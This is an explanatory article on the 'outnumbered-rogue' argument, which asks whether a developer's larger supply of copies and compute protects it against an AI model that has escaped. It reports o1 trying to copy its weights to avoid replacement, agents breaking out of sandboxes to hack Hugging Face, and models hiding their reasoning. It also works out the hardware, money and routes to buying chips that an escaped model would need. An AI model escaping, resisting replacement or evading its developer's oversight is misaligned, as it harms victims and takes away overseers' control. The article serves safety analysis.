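# The outnumbered-rogue argument: does a developer's advantage in copies and compute protect against an escaped AI model?

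## Escaped models, copies and compute

The outnumbered-rogue argument is about what would happen if an AI model copied itself onto computers outside its developer's control and kept working there against the developer's wishes. Nobody has yet reported such an escape. Some AI safety researchers find the prospect less alarming than it sounds because the developer could still run far more copies of the same model, on far more hardware, than the escaped model could. Others doubt that the developer could use this advantage in time, or that its own copies would side with it.

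### Weights, copies and hardware

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes the weights as "the numbers that store what it learned", and the mid-sized model in that article has 27 billion of them. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the output is good. After that, the weights normally stay fixed.

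Models of the same design differ in ability almost entirely because of their weights, and small changes to the weights can have a large effect. The Rio Times describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, edited 0.016% of a small model's weights. The small model's score on a 500-problem maths test went from 7.9% to 48.1%.

A model's weights are a very large file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. Training the strongest models takes billions of dollars and a great deal of specialist labour. A thief gets many of the same capabilities without that expense, as ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) points out, and can also run the model without the developer's safeguards. Many safeguards are separate software, such as filters that screen requests and monitors that track what the model does, and are not included in the weights file.

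In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and tools, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI later measured how readily a model would attack computer infrastructure during that same test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this tendency can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs inside ChatGPT's usual software with its usual standing instructions. Anyone who holds the model's weights can run it without that software or those instructions.

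People can have legitimate reasons to want a model without its developer's filters. When Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the work. The team switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, The Record reported. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret, so customers can only send text to the companies' servers and get text back.

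In this section, a *copy* is one running instance of a model, not a copy of its file. To produce each word, processing chips have to hold the model's weights in memory and do arithmetic with billions of them. Developers usually have several copies share one loaded set of weights on the same chips because it is cheaper, but each copy still needs its own share of processor time and memory for the text it is working on. Once the chips are full, running ten times as many copies at the same speed takes roughly ten times the hardware. *Compute* is the processing hardware and time available to run or train models.

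An escaped model could store copies of itself in a hundred places for almost no money and still have the compute to run only a handful, because running copies is expensive. The outnumbered-rogue argument depends on this difference between the cost of storing copies and the cost of running them.

### Self-exfiltration

Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, described the danger in a 2023 essay, *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*. A model self-exfiltrates when it copies its own weights to hardware that its developer does not control. An escaped model is one that has done this and is running against its developer's wishes.

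Leike's rule of thumb is that a developer controls a model if it runs on the developer's own servers. The developer can then switch it off. If the model runs on someone else's servers, the developer may still legally own it but have no quick way to stop it. Someone has to contact the people who run those machines, and they may not reply or may not want to help.

He also thought an escape would probably be irreversible, because backups are very easy for the model or a person to make and very hard to find, and the developer would have to secure every one. US officials gave the same reason for wanting to license exports of model weights. They wrote that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously", in a passage reproduced in Wccftech's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*.

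According to Leike, a model capable of escaping might never try, and if one did, the cause could be its own unwanted goals or a person, inside the company or outside it, who told it to go. Tests have trouble separating the ability to escape from the choice to do so. In 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o1 model a goal to pursue at all costs, then let it find memos about its planned replacement by a newer model. According to OpenAI's safety document, as quoted by Willison, o1 tried in 2% of cases to copy out what it took to be its weights and overwrite the newer model. Apollo described the exercise as a test of capability, so the 2% is not an estimate of how often a model would do this unprompted. The weights were also fake, so the result doesn't show whether o1 could have got real ones past a company's defences.

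Leike did not expect an escaped model to win. It would need a great many chips and world-class research skill to build a more capable successor, and it would probably have neither, so its abilities would fall behind as AI companies advanced. If it did have the skill to improve itself, he argued, its original owner could use the same skill to improve the original model, provided the owner's methods for controlling the improved versions were good enough. He thought the escaped model would more likely earn enough to pay its own cloud-computing bills, possibly through crime, and perhaps interfere with attempts to police rogue AI. He expected this to cause chaos and harm, but not a catastrophe.

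The developer's advantage is less reassuring because, as he observes, better security makes self-exfiltration harder, so the models that do escape will be the more capable ones.

### What "escape" can mean

News coverage in 2026 mostly used "escape" in a different sense. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) used it for models that got out of a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. By Leike's rule of thumb, those models had not escaped.

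An AI agent is a model connected to tools, and it runs across several machines. The confusion comes from picturing it as a single thing in a single place. One set of machines holds the weights and produces text. A program on another machine, called the harness or scaffold, reads the text and turns it into actions. Those actions happen on a third machine, often a sandbox, which is an isolated computer meant to keep mistakes from spreading. *A basic systems architecture for AI agents*, an online essay on how developers build these systems, argues that these jobs almost surely run on logically separate computers, and probably on physically separate ones. One reader who works at a startup that builds agents replied that their company runs them in separate data centres owned by other companies.

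An agent can therefore break out of its sandbox and into a stranger's network while its weights stay on the developer's servers. OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face. They reached the internet, took control of some of the company's servers, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Later that month, Anthropic revealed that its own models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). Where the weights are makes little difference to the victims, but it matters to the developer, which can end such an attack by shutting down its own servers.

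In a rogue internal deployment, the model runs on its developer's hardware without authorisation and outside the developer's monitoring. The weights haven't left the developer's systems, but the developer may not know which machines to switch off, or that it needs to. The July agents got partway there by gaining administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, which supported the virtual machines used in its tests. OpenAI's August summary doesn't describe them starting extra copies of the model there. If a model did so, the outnumbered-rogue argument would no longer apply in its usual form, because the rogue would be drawing on the compute that is supposed to give the developer its advantage.

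People discussing the Hugging Face attack online described a mixed case in which the harness escapes but the weights stay on the developer's servers. A program on an outside machine could keep sending requests to those servers with stolen credentials, or could buy access with stolen money once the model is on public sale. To the people it attacked, this would look just like an escaped model. But it would still depend on the developer's hardware, and the developer could cut it off by cancelling the account once someone identified which account it was using.

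A developer cannot cut off an escaped model by cancelling an account, because the weights are on hardware the developer cannot reach. From then on, the model runs on compute it has found for itself.

### The public record at the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, no public report describes a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) taking its own weights out of its developer's control. This is reassuring only to the extent that a developer would have noticed such an escape and disclosed it.

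The Hugging Face attack made both questions more pressing. Some commentators demanded that OpenAI produce as much evidence as it could, and enough to convince independent experts, that no copy of its model was running on somebody else's computer. They argued that although an escape was unlikely, a company whose agents had roamed the internet unnoticed for days should have to show its evidence. Others thought the demand had no basis, since nothing suggested that the agents had touched any weights. To reach them, the agents would have had to cross much more of OpenAI's internal network, setting off many more alarms, and then get a very large file past the limits that developers place on data leaving the machines where models run.

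The second group probably has the better case on the engineering. Some participants worried that the agents had taken full control of "the machine they were running on". According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, the agents controlled machines that hosted their sandboxes and supporting services. A model's actions happen on these machines, but its weights are usually kept elsewhere. The same report also records that the agents obtained access tokens for the services that manage OpenAI's cloud passwords and identities, which would make this separation less of a barrier.

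OpenAI's statements about weights mostly describe how it secured them. In an update to its first statement on the attack, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model chiefly responsible and restricted researchers' access to it. The technical report adds that OpenAI had locked down the weights of that model's whole family by 23 July, found one more saved version on 29 July, and moved them all into restricted storage. The August summary promises tighter control over access to weights in future but does not say whether any had left OpenAI's systems. OpenAI described its own compromised systems in such embarrassing detail that a concealed loss of weights seems unlikely, but securing the copies it knew about does not show whether there were others.

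It is unclear whether OpenAI would have known about an escape. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The outside investigation doesn't settle the question either. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI on behalf of the research organisation METR, studying how the agents had behaved and why. OpenAI set the period in scope as 7 to 13 July, according to a post under the same title by Greenblatt (2026). The agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July, after that period had ended.

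If the law required developers to report escapes, a lack of reports would be better evidence that none had happened, but the rules under discussion after the Hugging Face attack have gaps. Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In the United States, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July. The bill would require developers to report events such as a "loss-of-control scenario", but only when they occur outside structured testing, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The Hugging Face attack began inside a structured test, and an escape could too.

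Disclosures have kept coming, and none of them changes the answer. By August METR had documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers; The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes them as cases of agents acting against users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results. In October the Canadian developer Cohere reported that a Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, had tried during a security test to upload a file to a server in Beijing. That sounds like the real thing until one looks at the file. It held a short piece of placeholder text, and the sandbox blocked it, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. (Anyone can download that model's weights anyway, so it had nothing to smuggle.)

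In November Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, described unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic that hid their reasoning and were sometimes impossible to control in tests. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* mentions no weights leaving the companies. The preprint behind the Rio Times article came out the same month. In it, an open-weight model rewrote some of its own weights. The researchers had given it the file and cut off its internet access, so this was not an escape. But the result is slightly relevant to Leike's expectation that an escaped model would become outdated, because the rewriting took one graphics chip and a few hours. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on maths problems by 6.6 percentage points. Three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves, and nobody appears to have replicated the result.

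In December the Financial Times reported that security assessments of how well OpenAI and Anthropic guard their weights put both companies at or slightly below level three on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. ProtoThema describes level three as good enough against conventional attacks but not against espionage by technically advanced states. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the ratings come from two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify them. The ratings concern human thieves, who start from outside, whereas a model already works within the company's systems. Theft by humans would not count as self-exfiltration, and a state that stole the weights could probably find far more hardware to run them on than a model acting alone.

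## The argument and its premises

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has used the example of 100,000 copies inside the company and about 10 outside to illustrate the developer's advantage over an escaped model. All the copies have the same weights, so they should be about equally clever, and the side with 10,000 times as many ought to win.

The fullest statements of this idea are about an AI with bad goals in a world full of AIs that work for people, and an escaped model is a special case of this.

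### Barak and North Korea

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (January 2025), Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, made six claims and deliberately left out hedges. The last is that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI that is far more capable than people and has goals that conflict with theirs.

Barak gives the example of Kim Jong Un's North Korea, which by the estimate he uses has more than 50 nuclear bombs at least as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. A country with that arsenal might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but North Korea today is a pariah that ranks 178th in GDP per person, because other countries are so much more powerful. Barak concludes that the damage a hostile party can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. He accepts that a lone superintelligence bent on destroying humanity would succeed,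 but he thinks that if many parties had superintelligent systems, the outcome would depend on how much of that intelligence each side had.

Barak treats intelligence, as a first approximation, as measurable in units of compute, so a party with a hundred times the compute controls about a hundred times the intelligence. Either side can use compute for attack, defence or ordinary business. He argues that order holds today because the police, armies and other defenders command far more resources than criminals, terrorists and rogue states do. Better AI multiplies what each side can do with its resources, so order should survive if the defenders keep a big enough lead.

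Barak grants that the multiplier might be larger for attackers and that the safe ratio of defence to attack could change, but he argues that the multiplier is finite, so some lead is large enough to offset it. He also expects the difficulty of an attack to grow faster than its scale. He points out that killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing a thousand in many small ones. One reader replied that terrorists may see little point in killing more people at once, in which case their record is weak evidence of how difficult it is.

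Barak also doubts that attackers usually lack intelligence. He argues that defenders have often had the greater need for more of it, both military intelligence and intelligence in the ordinary sense, as before Pearl Harbor, 11 September 2001 and 7 October 2023.

Barak's views conflict with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that at some level of technology civilisation will be devastated by default. Barak thinks that as long as aligned AIs dominate, they will discover any dangerous technology first and give people time to prepare. In an exchange with readers, he added that he meant complete domination, closer to the United States' nuclear balance with North Korea than to its balance with Russia.

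A reader answered that deflecting an asteroid is possible in principle, but the people of 1825 could not have done it with a few years' warning, even if all of them had worked on it. This is a good objection, because even if a finite amount of defence would be enough, defenders may not have that amount or be able to get it in time.

The North Korea example is also only partly reassuring. Other countries have contained it, but they did not stop it from building nuclear weapons, and those weapons are probably a large part of why nobody tries to remove its government. Other countries also know where North Korea is, while a developer may not know where an escaped model is running. The comparison fits a model that survives, does some harm and never comes close to ruling anything. It gives little reason to think a developer could find every copy and shut it down.

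Barak writes that an unaligned superintelligence could still cause massive harm, and that much depends on the goals people give the other superintelligent systems and on whether they can make sure those systems really pursue them. Earlier in the essay he argues that a fixed and sufficiently high share of compute should always go to safety research, monitoring and mitigation, so he doesn't assume that compute used to serve customers will also provide defense.

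Barak was not writing about a developer facing an escaped copy of its own model. The two sides are easier to compare in that case, because copies with identical weights have roughly equal ability and the sides differ only in how many copies they run and how fast. But the defenders are harder to trust, because they are the same model as the one that has just gone rogue.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

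The general form of the argument is older. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a world in which humans control 99% of the resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. He asked whether humans could expect to keep 99% of the influence over the long-run future.

Jessica Taylor, whose argument Christiano takes up, had reasoned that humans who start with 99% of the resources can expect to end up with 99% of the influence. The humans can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group is as good as the AI at turning resources into influence, all 100 players are in identical positions. By symmetry, each can then expect 1% of the influence, which gives the humans 99% in total.

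The argument depends on human groups being as good as the AI at gaining influence, which Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for any plan an unaligned AI might follow to shape the distant future, a human group of about the same size has a comparable plan that would gain it about as much *flexible* influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for. Christiano includes this condition because people don't yet know what they want in the long run.

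The name comes from game theory. In some games where an extra move can never hurt, mathematicians can prove that the second player has no winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible. The proof doesn't require anyone to know the strategy or take it from an opponent. Christiano made a similar point when a commenter, Wei Dai, asked how the copying would work. He said an aligned AI would use whatever procedure its rival had used to find its plan, rather than watch the rival and imitate it.

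Making money is the easiest strategy to copy, because an aligned AI can do exactly what an unaligned one would do, except that the money goes into a different bank account. Copying a rival's search for allies works only for the larger side. If an AI favours partners who share its values, a majority can do the same, but a minority that copies a majority will find fewer partners. Christiano admits that he has no clean argument for the assumption as a whole. He treats it as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail.

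If the assumption holds for a developer with 10,000 copies for every one that has escaped, the escaped model can expect about 0.01% of whatever the two sides are competing for. But the assumption implies only that each side keeps its starting share, not that the larger side defeats the smaller one. In Christiano's example, the unaligned AI still ends up with its 1%. Another commenter, Rohin Shah, noted that humans could do better than this by coordinating to shut down any unaligned AI.

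Christiano thinks the assumption is most likely to fail through misalignment. If people can build clever AIs but can't align them, building a very clever AI would help someone who wants to fill the universe with paperclips, but not people with other goals. Shah agreed that humans who had solved alignment, held 99% of the resources and avoided fighting each other would probably keep their 99%. He was less sure how they would reach that position. He worried about scenarios in which people fail to solve alignment and deploy their AIs anyway, and he expected unaligned AIs to end up with most of the resources in those scenarios. Shah's doubt is hard to avoid for a developer whose own model has just escaped, because the escape is evidence that alignment has failed.

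Some threats are also available to only one side. Humans need food, air and working ecosystems, so an AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten them with an engineered plague, and they could not make the same threat in return. Christiano observes that humans can also have threats of this kind, since machines depend on complicated infrastructure. Wei Dai pointed out that some people would like everyone dead, for example to end suffering, and might build an AI with that aim. Christiano agreed that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage.

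Human attackers or AIs could also try to influence the people an aligned AI serves. If the AI's goal is whatever its user wants, an attacker can change what the user wants instead of attacking the AI.

Wei Dai's main objection was that if people insist that their AI respect their own judgement about what to do, it may be unable to use good strategies that are too subtle for them to understand, while a rival could use them. Christiano replied that users who expected the rival's resources to prove more useful would want their AI to gather the same kind. Wei Dai answered that if he played chess against a superhuman program, he would know that it was getting into better positions but could do nothing about it unless he handed every decision to an AI of his own. Christiano's reply works only if users are willing to let their AI act on reasons they can't follow in detail, which would be hard for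 people who have just lost control of a model.

Taylor's symmetry argument also assumes a fixed prize, so that one player's gain is another's loss. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, pointed out that real conflicts have no fixed prize. A party can bargain by threatening to destroy what everyone values. A small group also has less reason to contribute to shared goods, such as a lower risk of extinction, and benefits just as much when the large group provides them.

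The sharpest objection, from a separate online discussion, is that a fight can end with one side eliminating the other, and then their shares of resources no longer matter. If the small side has kept its existence secret, the other 99% don't know they have an opponent, so they can't choose a strategy against it. Another participant thought, without giving a calculation, that current technology favours attackers so heavily that a group bent on destruction would have a high chance of success with 0.25% of the world's resources. If that is right, a lead of about 400 to 1 is not enough.

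### Falling behind and losing a fight

People use the developer's advantage to support two conclusions. In the *race version*, the escaped model survives but falls further and further behind in capability and wealth, until it no longer matters much. In the *contest version*, the escaped model attacks something, or tries to take something over, and loses because the defenders have more copies. Barak's thesis is mainly a contest argument, while Leike's expectation that an escaped model would become outdated is a race argument.

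The race version got its most direct test in 2024, after Charbel-Raphael Segerie published *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*. Autonomous replication and adaptation is when an AI spreads from computer to computer, earns the money it needs to run, and changes itself to avoid detection and shutdown.

Segerie argued that if a graphics chip costs $1 an hour to rent, an AI that can reliably earn more than that on one chip can rent a second, and the two can then pay for more. The number of AIs would grow exponentially at first, although he expected it to level off. He compared the result to an endemic virus, because the AIs could spread again from a single surviving copy and wiping them all out would cost too much. Selection would favour the copies that were best at surviving, and he thought this would eventually push them towards taking over. For an AI able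 to hide and resist shutdown, he put the chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60%.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong took the opposite view, arguing that escaped models would have to live at the fringes of society and constantly fend off people trying to find them. As Leike had argued, they would also struggle to keep up with the leading AI companies on far less compute. Once they were spending large sums of money, they would have to fool the police as well. The commenter was more worried about the millions of possibly misaligned models that people would run on purpose, including some models doing AI research.

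This commenter also used North Korea as an analogy. If the United States and China were racing to invent a weapon far worse than the nuclear bomb, North Korea's weapons programme might be a problem, but it would always be a smaller one, and it would matter less as the other two pulled ahead. The commenter limited the argument to models around human level or slightly above it, and said that escaped superintelligences "would be pretty terrible".

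Segerie and the commenter disagree less about the facts than they seem to, since an AI can be impossible to wipe out and still fall behind. They disagree about how much a permanent population of weaker rogue AIs would matter. The commenter thought it would be annoying and some people would die, but that this harm was small next to the benefits of AI. Segerie was thinking about what the population might turn into if it had years to adapt.

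The developer would probably stay wealthier than an escaped model, even though the model could earn money in several ways. In another discussion, a commenter noted that it would not have to recover the cost of its own training, so it could charge less than the companies that do. It could also take work those companies refuse, such as cybercrime. It might even be more productive than the copies it left behind, because a company may struggle to get good work out of a misaligned model, while an escaped one works for itself. The commenter still presumed that it would have little money compared with a leading AI company. An escaped model might therefore grow quickly for a while and still be much poorer than its developer.

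The developer's lead in capability looks less secure. A participant in the 2024 exchange asked why a good hacker would need to improve itself when it could steal the leading companies' progress. An escaped model that stole the weights of its developer's next model would catch up in capability without training anything. It would still need enough hardware to run them, so the developer would keep its advantage in copies.

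### What a slowdown would change

The race version of the argument assumes that the developer keeps building more powerful models. In the 2024 exchange, the first commenter wrote that an escaped model would face a "huge compute penalty" and would need to be exceptionally good at surviving or improving itself to keep up, unless there was a big slowdown. The person replying had such a slowdown in mind. Clear evidence of dangerous AI might persuade developers and governments to pause work on more powerful models. Escaped models would have no reason to pause too, and could overtake the companies.

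The first commenter replied that slowing the whole industry requires a great deal of coordination, and that a world capable of it could also cut off escaped models' access to compute. The other accepted that this reduced the risk but thought cutting off access might be considerably harder than slowing the industry, because a largely autonomous AI doesn't need the human employees who make an ordinary AI project fairly easy to track down. This commenter guessed that powerful AIs in the wild might make a serious attempt to slow down 20% less likely to work, but was also unsure how fast AI research would go once AIs did most of it. The faster it goes, the more a pause would let escaped models catch up.

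The reply seems to me stronger than the argument only if a slowdown is long. An escaped model with a few chips would gain very little on its developer in two weeks, but it might gain a lot over several years, especially if outsiders kept publishing better methods it could use.

One commenter sketched a case in which a model escapes and starts preparing to build a much stronger successor. The developer doesn't know why the model went wrong, and has been relying on the same model for most of its own research. Stopping may let the escaped model get ahead, but racing means using AIs that the developer now has good reason to distrust. The race version of the argument is therefore reassuring only if the developer never has to slow down, and an escape is one of the events most likely to make it want to.

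The contest version depends much less on this. A developer that stops training new models still has its data centres and can use the idle chips for defence. It loses that option only if the pause also covers running its models, as one of OpenAI's pauses did in 2026.

### Five premises

The contest version needs five things to be true:

1. The developer can run many more copies than the escaped model can.
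2. Having more copies makes a side stronger, roughly in proportion to their number.
3. The developer puts enough of its copies to work on defence before the harm is done.
4. Those copies do the work as intended, and don't quietly fail at it or help the other side.
5. Defence doesn't need so many more copies than attack that the developer's lead is too small.

Barak states or implies most of these premises. He uses compute as a measure of intelligence, which links numbers to strength, and he calls for a fixed share of compute for safety, which would help to get copies working in time. He treats the defenders' loyalty as a condition that people have to meet. A reader who broadly agreed with him made the same reservation. This reader thought that people could potentially win a war even against a rogue AI substantially more capable than humans, but that the chances would depend heavily on which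 AIs the defenders could use, since those might be misaligned too.

An inequality shows how the premises fit together. It is this reference's own simplification, and none of the people discussed above has put the argument this way:

R × a × f > k

The numerical ratio, *R*, is the developer's number of copies divided by the escaped model's, with all copies running at the same speed. The assigned share, *a*, is the fraction of its copies that the developer assigns to defence in time to matter. The faithful share, *f*, is the fraction of those copies that do the work as intended. Multiplying the three gives the number of useful defenders for each escaped copy.

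The exchange ratio, *k*, is the number of defending copies needed to offset one attacking copy in a given kind of contest. It is 1 when one defender can offset one attacker, and it rises with the attacker's advantage. The defenders come out ahead when the left side of the inequality is greater than *k*.

Take Shlegeris's figures, which make *R* 10,000. Suppose that the developer assigns 1% of its copies to defence in time, and that every one of them is loyal, so that *a* is 0.01 and *f* is 1:

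10,000 × 0.01 × 1 = 100

Of the 100,000 copies inside the company, 1,000 are defending against the 10 outside, which is 100 defenders for each escaped copy. That is a comfortable margin if *k* is 5 or 10, but the defenders only break even if *k* is 100, a figure that comes from a dispute over biological weapons. The developer has then lost the advantage of its 10,000 to 1 lead, even though no copy has betrayed it, because the other 99,000 copies are working on other tasks.

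Because the terms multiply, a very small value for any one of them can cancel a large lead in the others. If the developer doesn't notice the escape until the damage is done, *a* is zero and *R* makes no difference. *R* also makes no difference if none of the assigned copies is faithful. The inequality can overstate the developer's advantage when copies are disloyal, because it counts a disloyal copy as useless, and one that passed the defenders' plans to the escaped model would do more harm than an idle one.

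It also oversimplifies *k*, because the exchange ratio differs between hacking, biological attack and everything else an escaped model might try. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an analysis of how defensive AI might hold off hostile AI, warns that an attacker who wins in any one area sufficient for a takeover can break the whole defence. The developer would have to spread its defenders over several areas, while the escaped model could concentrate on the one with the highest *k*. The same analysis points out that defenders must obey the law and attackers need not, which makes defence harder still.

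Some of the simplifications instead weaken the developer's case. If Barak is right that the resources needed for an attack grow faster than its scale, *k* should fall as the attacker becomes more ambitious, and an attempt to kill everyone would be easier to resist than its severity suggests. The inequality also counts only the developer's own copies. Other AI companies, governments and security firms would have models too, and many would have reason to help stop the escaped model.

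The argument assumes that strength is proportional to the number of copies, which isn't true for every task. A thousand copies can search a thousand programs for flaws at once, but they can't make a thousand times as much progress on a problem whose steps have to be done in order. The figure of 10 escaped copies is also only illustrative. One participant in the 2024 exchange argued that an AI good enough at hacking might take over most of the computers on the internet and end up with more compute than the AI companies, which would leave the developer outnumbered.

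## How many copies each side can run and what numbers are worth

Both sides run the same model, so the ratio of their copies is roughly the ratio of their hardware. This makes *R* easier to estimate, because outsiders know quite a lot about how much hardware the big developers use and very little about how many copies they run.

### The developer's hardware

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, measures hardware in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and a chip that can do 2.3 times as many calculations per second counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026).

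OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.19 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). These are loose estimates, and OpenAI's true figure could be from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Epoch AI puts roughly 700,000 at a single Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic.

Both companies have grown since. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that their computing power would grow about fourfold in 2026, which would give OpenAI around 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The 2025 figures rest on firmer evidence, so they are better for calculations.

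Estimating how many copies the hardware can run takes more guesswork. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, starts from an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. (A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one.) If a person thinks through about 240,000 tokens in a working day, GPT-5 was doing the work of 80 million people. But GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a programming task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. By that measure, it was doing the work of only 2.4 million to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods to get 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

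A digital worker in this sense is an amount of work, not a copy, and the number of copies depends on how fast each one runs. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* uses 35 tokens a second as the slowest acceptable speed for one user. At that speed, about 6 million copies running at once would produce 19 trillion tokens a day.

Forecasts are higher. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to use 6% of its hardware to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped worldwide through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents based on frontier models at once.

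Most of OpenAI's 6 million copies would already have been busy answering customers, though. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between serving models and research and development. If OpenAI kept serving its customers, it would have had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for everything else, including training runs it might not want to stop. It could take hardware back from customers in an emergency, but that would cost it revenue and break things that people rely on. It also couldn't redirect the copies that Microsoft runs for its own cloud customers on hardware OpenAI doesn't operate. Epoch AI thinks these might add about 25% to the total.

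### What the escaped model would need

Developers don't publish the size of their best models. Participants in the 2024 exchange about autonomous replication guessed that a future frontier model's weights might take up 10 terabytes at eight bits per weight, or 5 terabytes if stored less precisely, at four bits. Both figures correspond to about 10 trillion weights.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The usual machine has eight of them, or 640 gigabytes, so even the 5-terabyte version needs eight machines before there is any room for the text the copies are working on. One participant worked through the 10-terabyte version on 20 machines with an ordinary data-centre connection of one gigabyte per second between them:

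1. Each machine holds a twentieth of the model, does its part of the calculation for a token, and passes about 32 kilobytes of intermediate results to the next machine.
2. The connection can therefore carry about 30,000 tokens a second, or perhaps 15,000 allowing for waste.
3. The model uses only a quarter of its weights for any one token, which comes to about 250 billion operations per token on each machine.
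4. At 15,000 tokens a second, each machine is working at 20 to 25% of its capacity, which is respectable for this kind of work.

The participant concluded that such a connection was borderline but would probably work. An escaped model would therefore need only 160 good chips in one place, not a specially built AI data centre.

Those chips could produce as much text as about 430 copies running at 35 tokens a second, but no single copy could run that fast. Every token goes through all 20 machines in turn, and when many copies share the system, each machine must read nearly all of its half-terabyte of weights from memory each time. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so the full trip takes more than a third of a second. The escaped model could run many copies, but each would produce fewer than three tokens a second.

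Newer hardware removes this problem. Nvidia's GB200 rack links 72 chips and has 13.4 terabytes of memory, and its successor, the GB300, has 20.7, according to Epoch AI. Either could hold the 10-terabyte model. The chips in a rack can read their shares of the weights simultaneously, at a combined 576 terabytes a second, so one pass takes about 17 milliseconds and a copy could produce up to 58 tokens a second. If the rack ran the 5-terabyte version at 5 to 30% of its peak speed, the range Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI, it could support roughly 200 to 1,200 copies at 35 tokens a second.

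Shlegeris's scenario of 10 copies outside the company is probably wrong for a model this large. The escaped model would more likely run either no copies, for lack of memory, or hundreds. His ratio is much more plausible. A GB200 rack is equivalent to about 180 H100s, so OpenAI's hardware at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 9,700 racks.

The ratio falls quickly if the escaped model gets more hardware. Epoch AI's reference estimate for the AI chips operating worldwide at that time is 16 million H100-equivalents.

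| Escaped model's hardware | H100-equivalents | *R*, using all of OpenAI's hardware | *R*, leaving customers their half |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GB200 rack | 180 | 9,700 | 4,800 |
| 100 racks | 18,000 | 97 | 48 |
| 1% of the world's working AI chips | 160,000 | 11 | 5 |
| 5% of the world's working AI chips | 800,000 | 2 | 1 |

The last column already excludes the customers' copies, so the assigned share, *a*, has to be a fraction of the remaining hardware to avoid subtracting those copies twice.

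### Paying for more

OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. If its hardware averaged about a million H100-equivalents over the year, each cost around $16,000 for the year. At that price, a GB200 rack costs about $2.9 million a year, or $8,000 a day, and 100 racks cost about $290 million a year. An escaped model would probably pay more, because it would have difficulty signing a long-term contract under its own name.

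Current models might not be able to earn even the first of these sums. In a test described in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four attempts. That is far short of $8,000 a day, though four attempts are not many, and an escaped model might commit crimes that a model in a test would not.

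Buying the hardware might be easier than earning the money. One participant in the 2024 exchange listed ways to get chips: pay people to buy them in shops, take deliveries through intermediaries, or set up fake AI start-ups. Another had rented three eight-chip H100 machines the previous week without an identity check. Three machines are too few for a 5-terabyte model but plenty for a smaller one. A more sceptical participant thought that crime was hard to stop, but that payments for compute were relatively easy to block and a larger operation would be easier to detect. Even the participant who listed ways to get chips did not claim that rogue AIs could get 5% of the world's supply.

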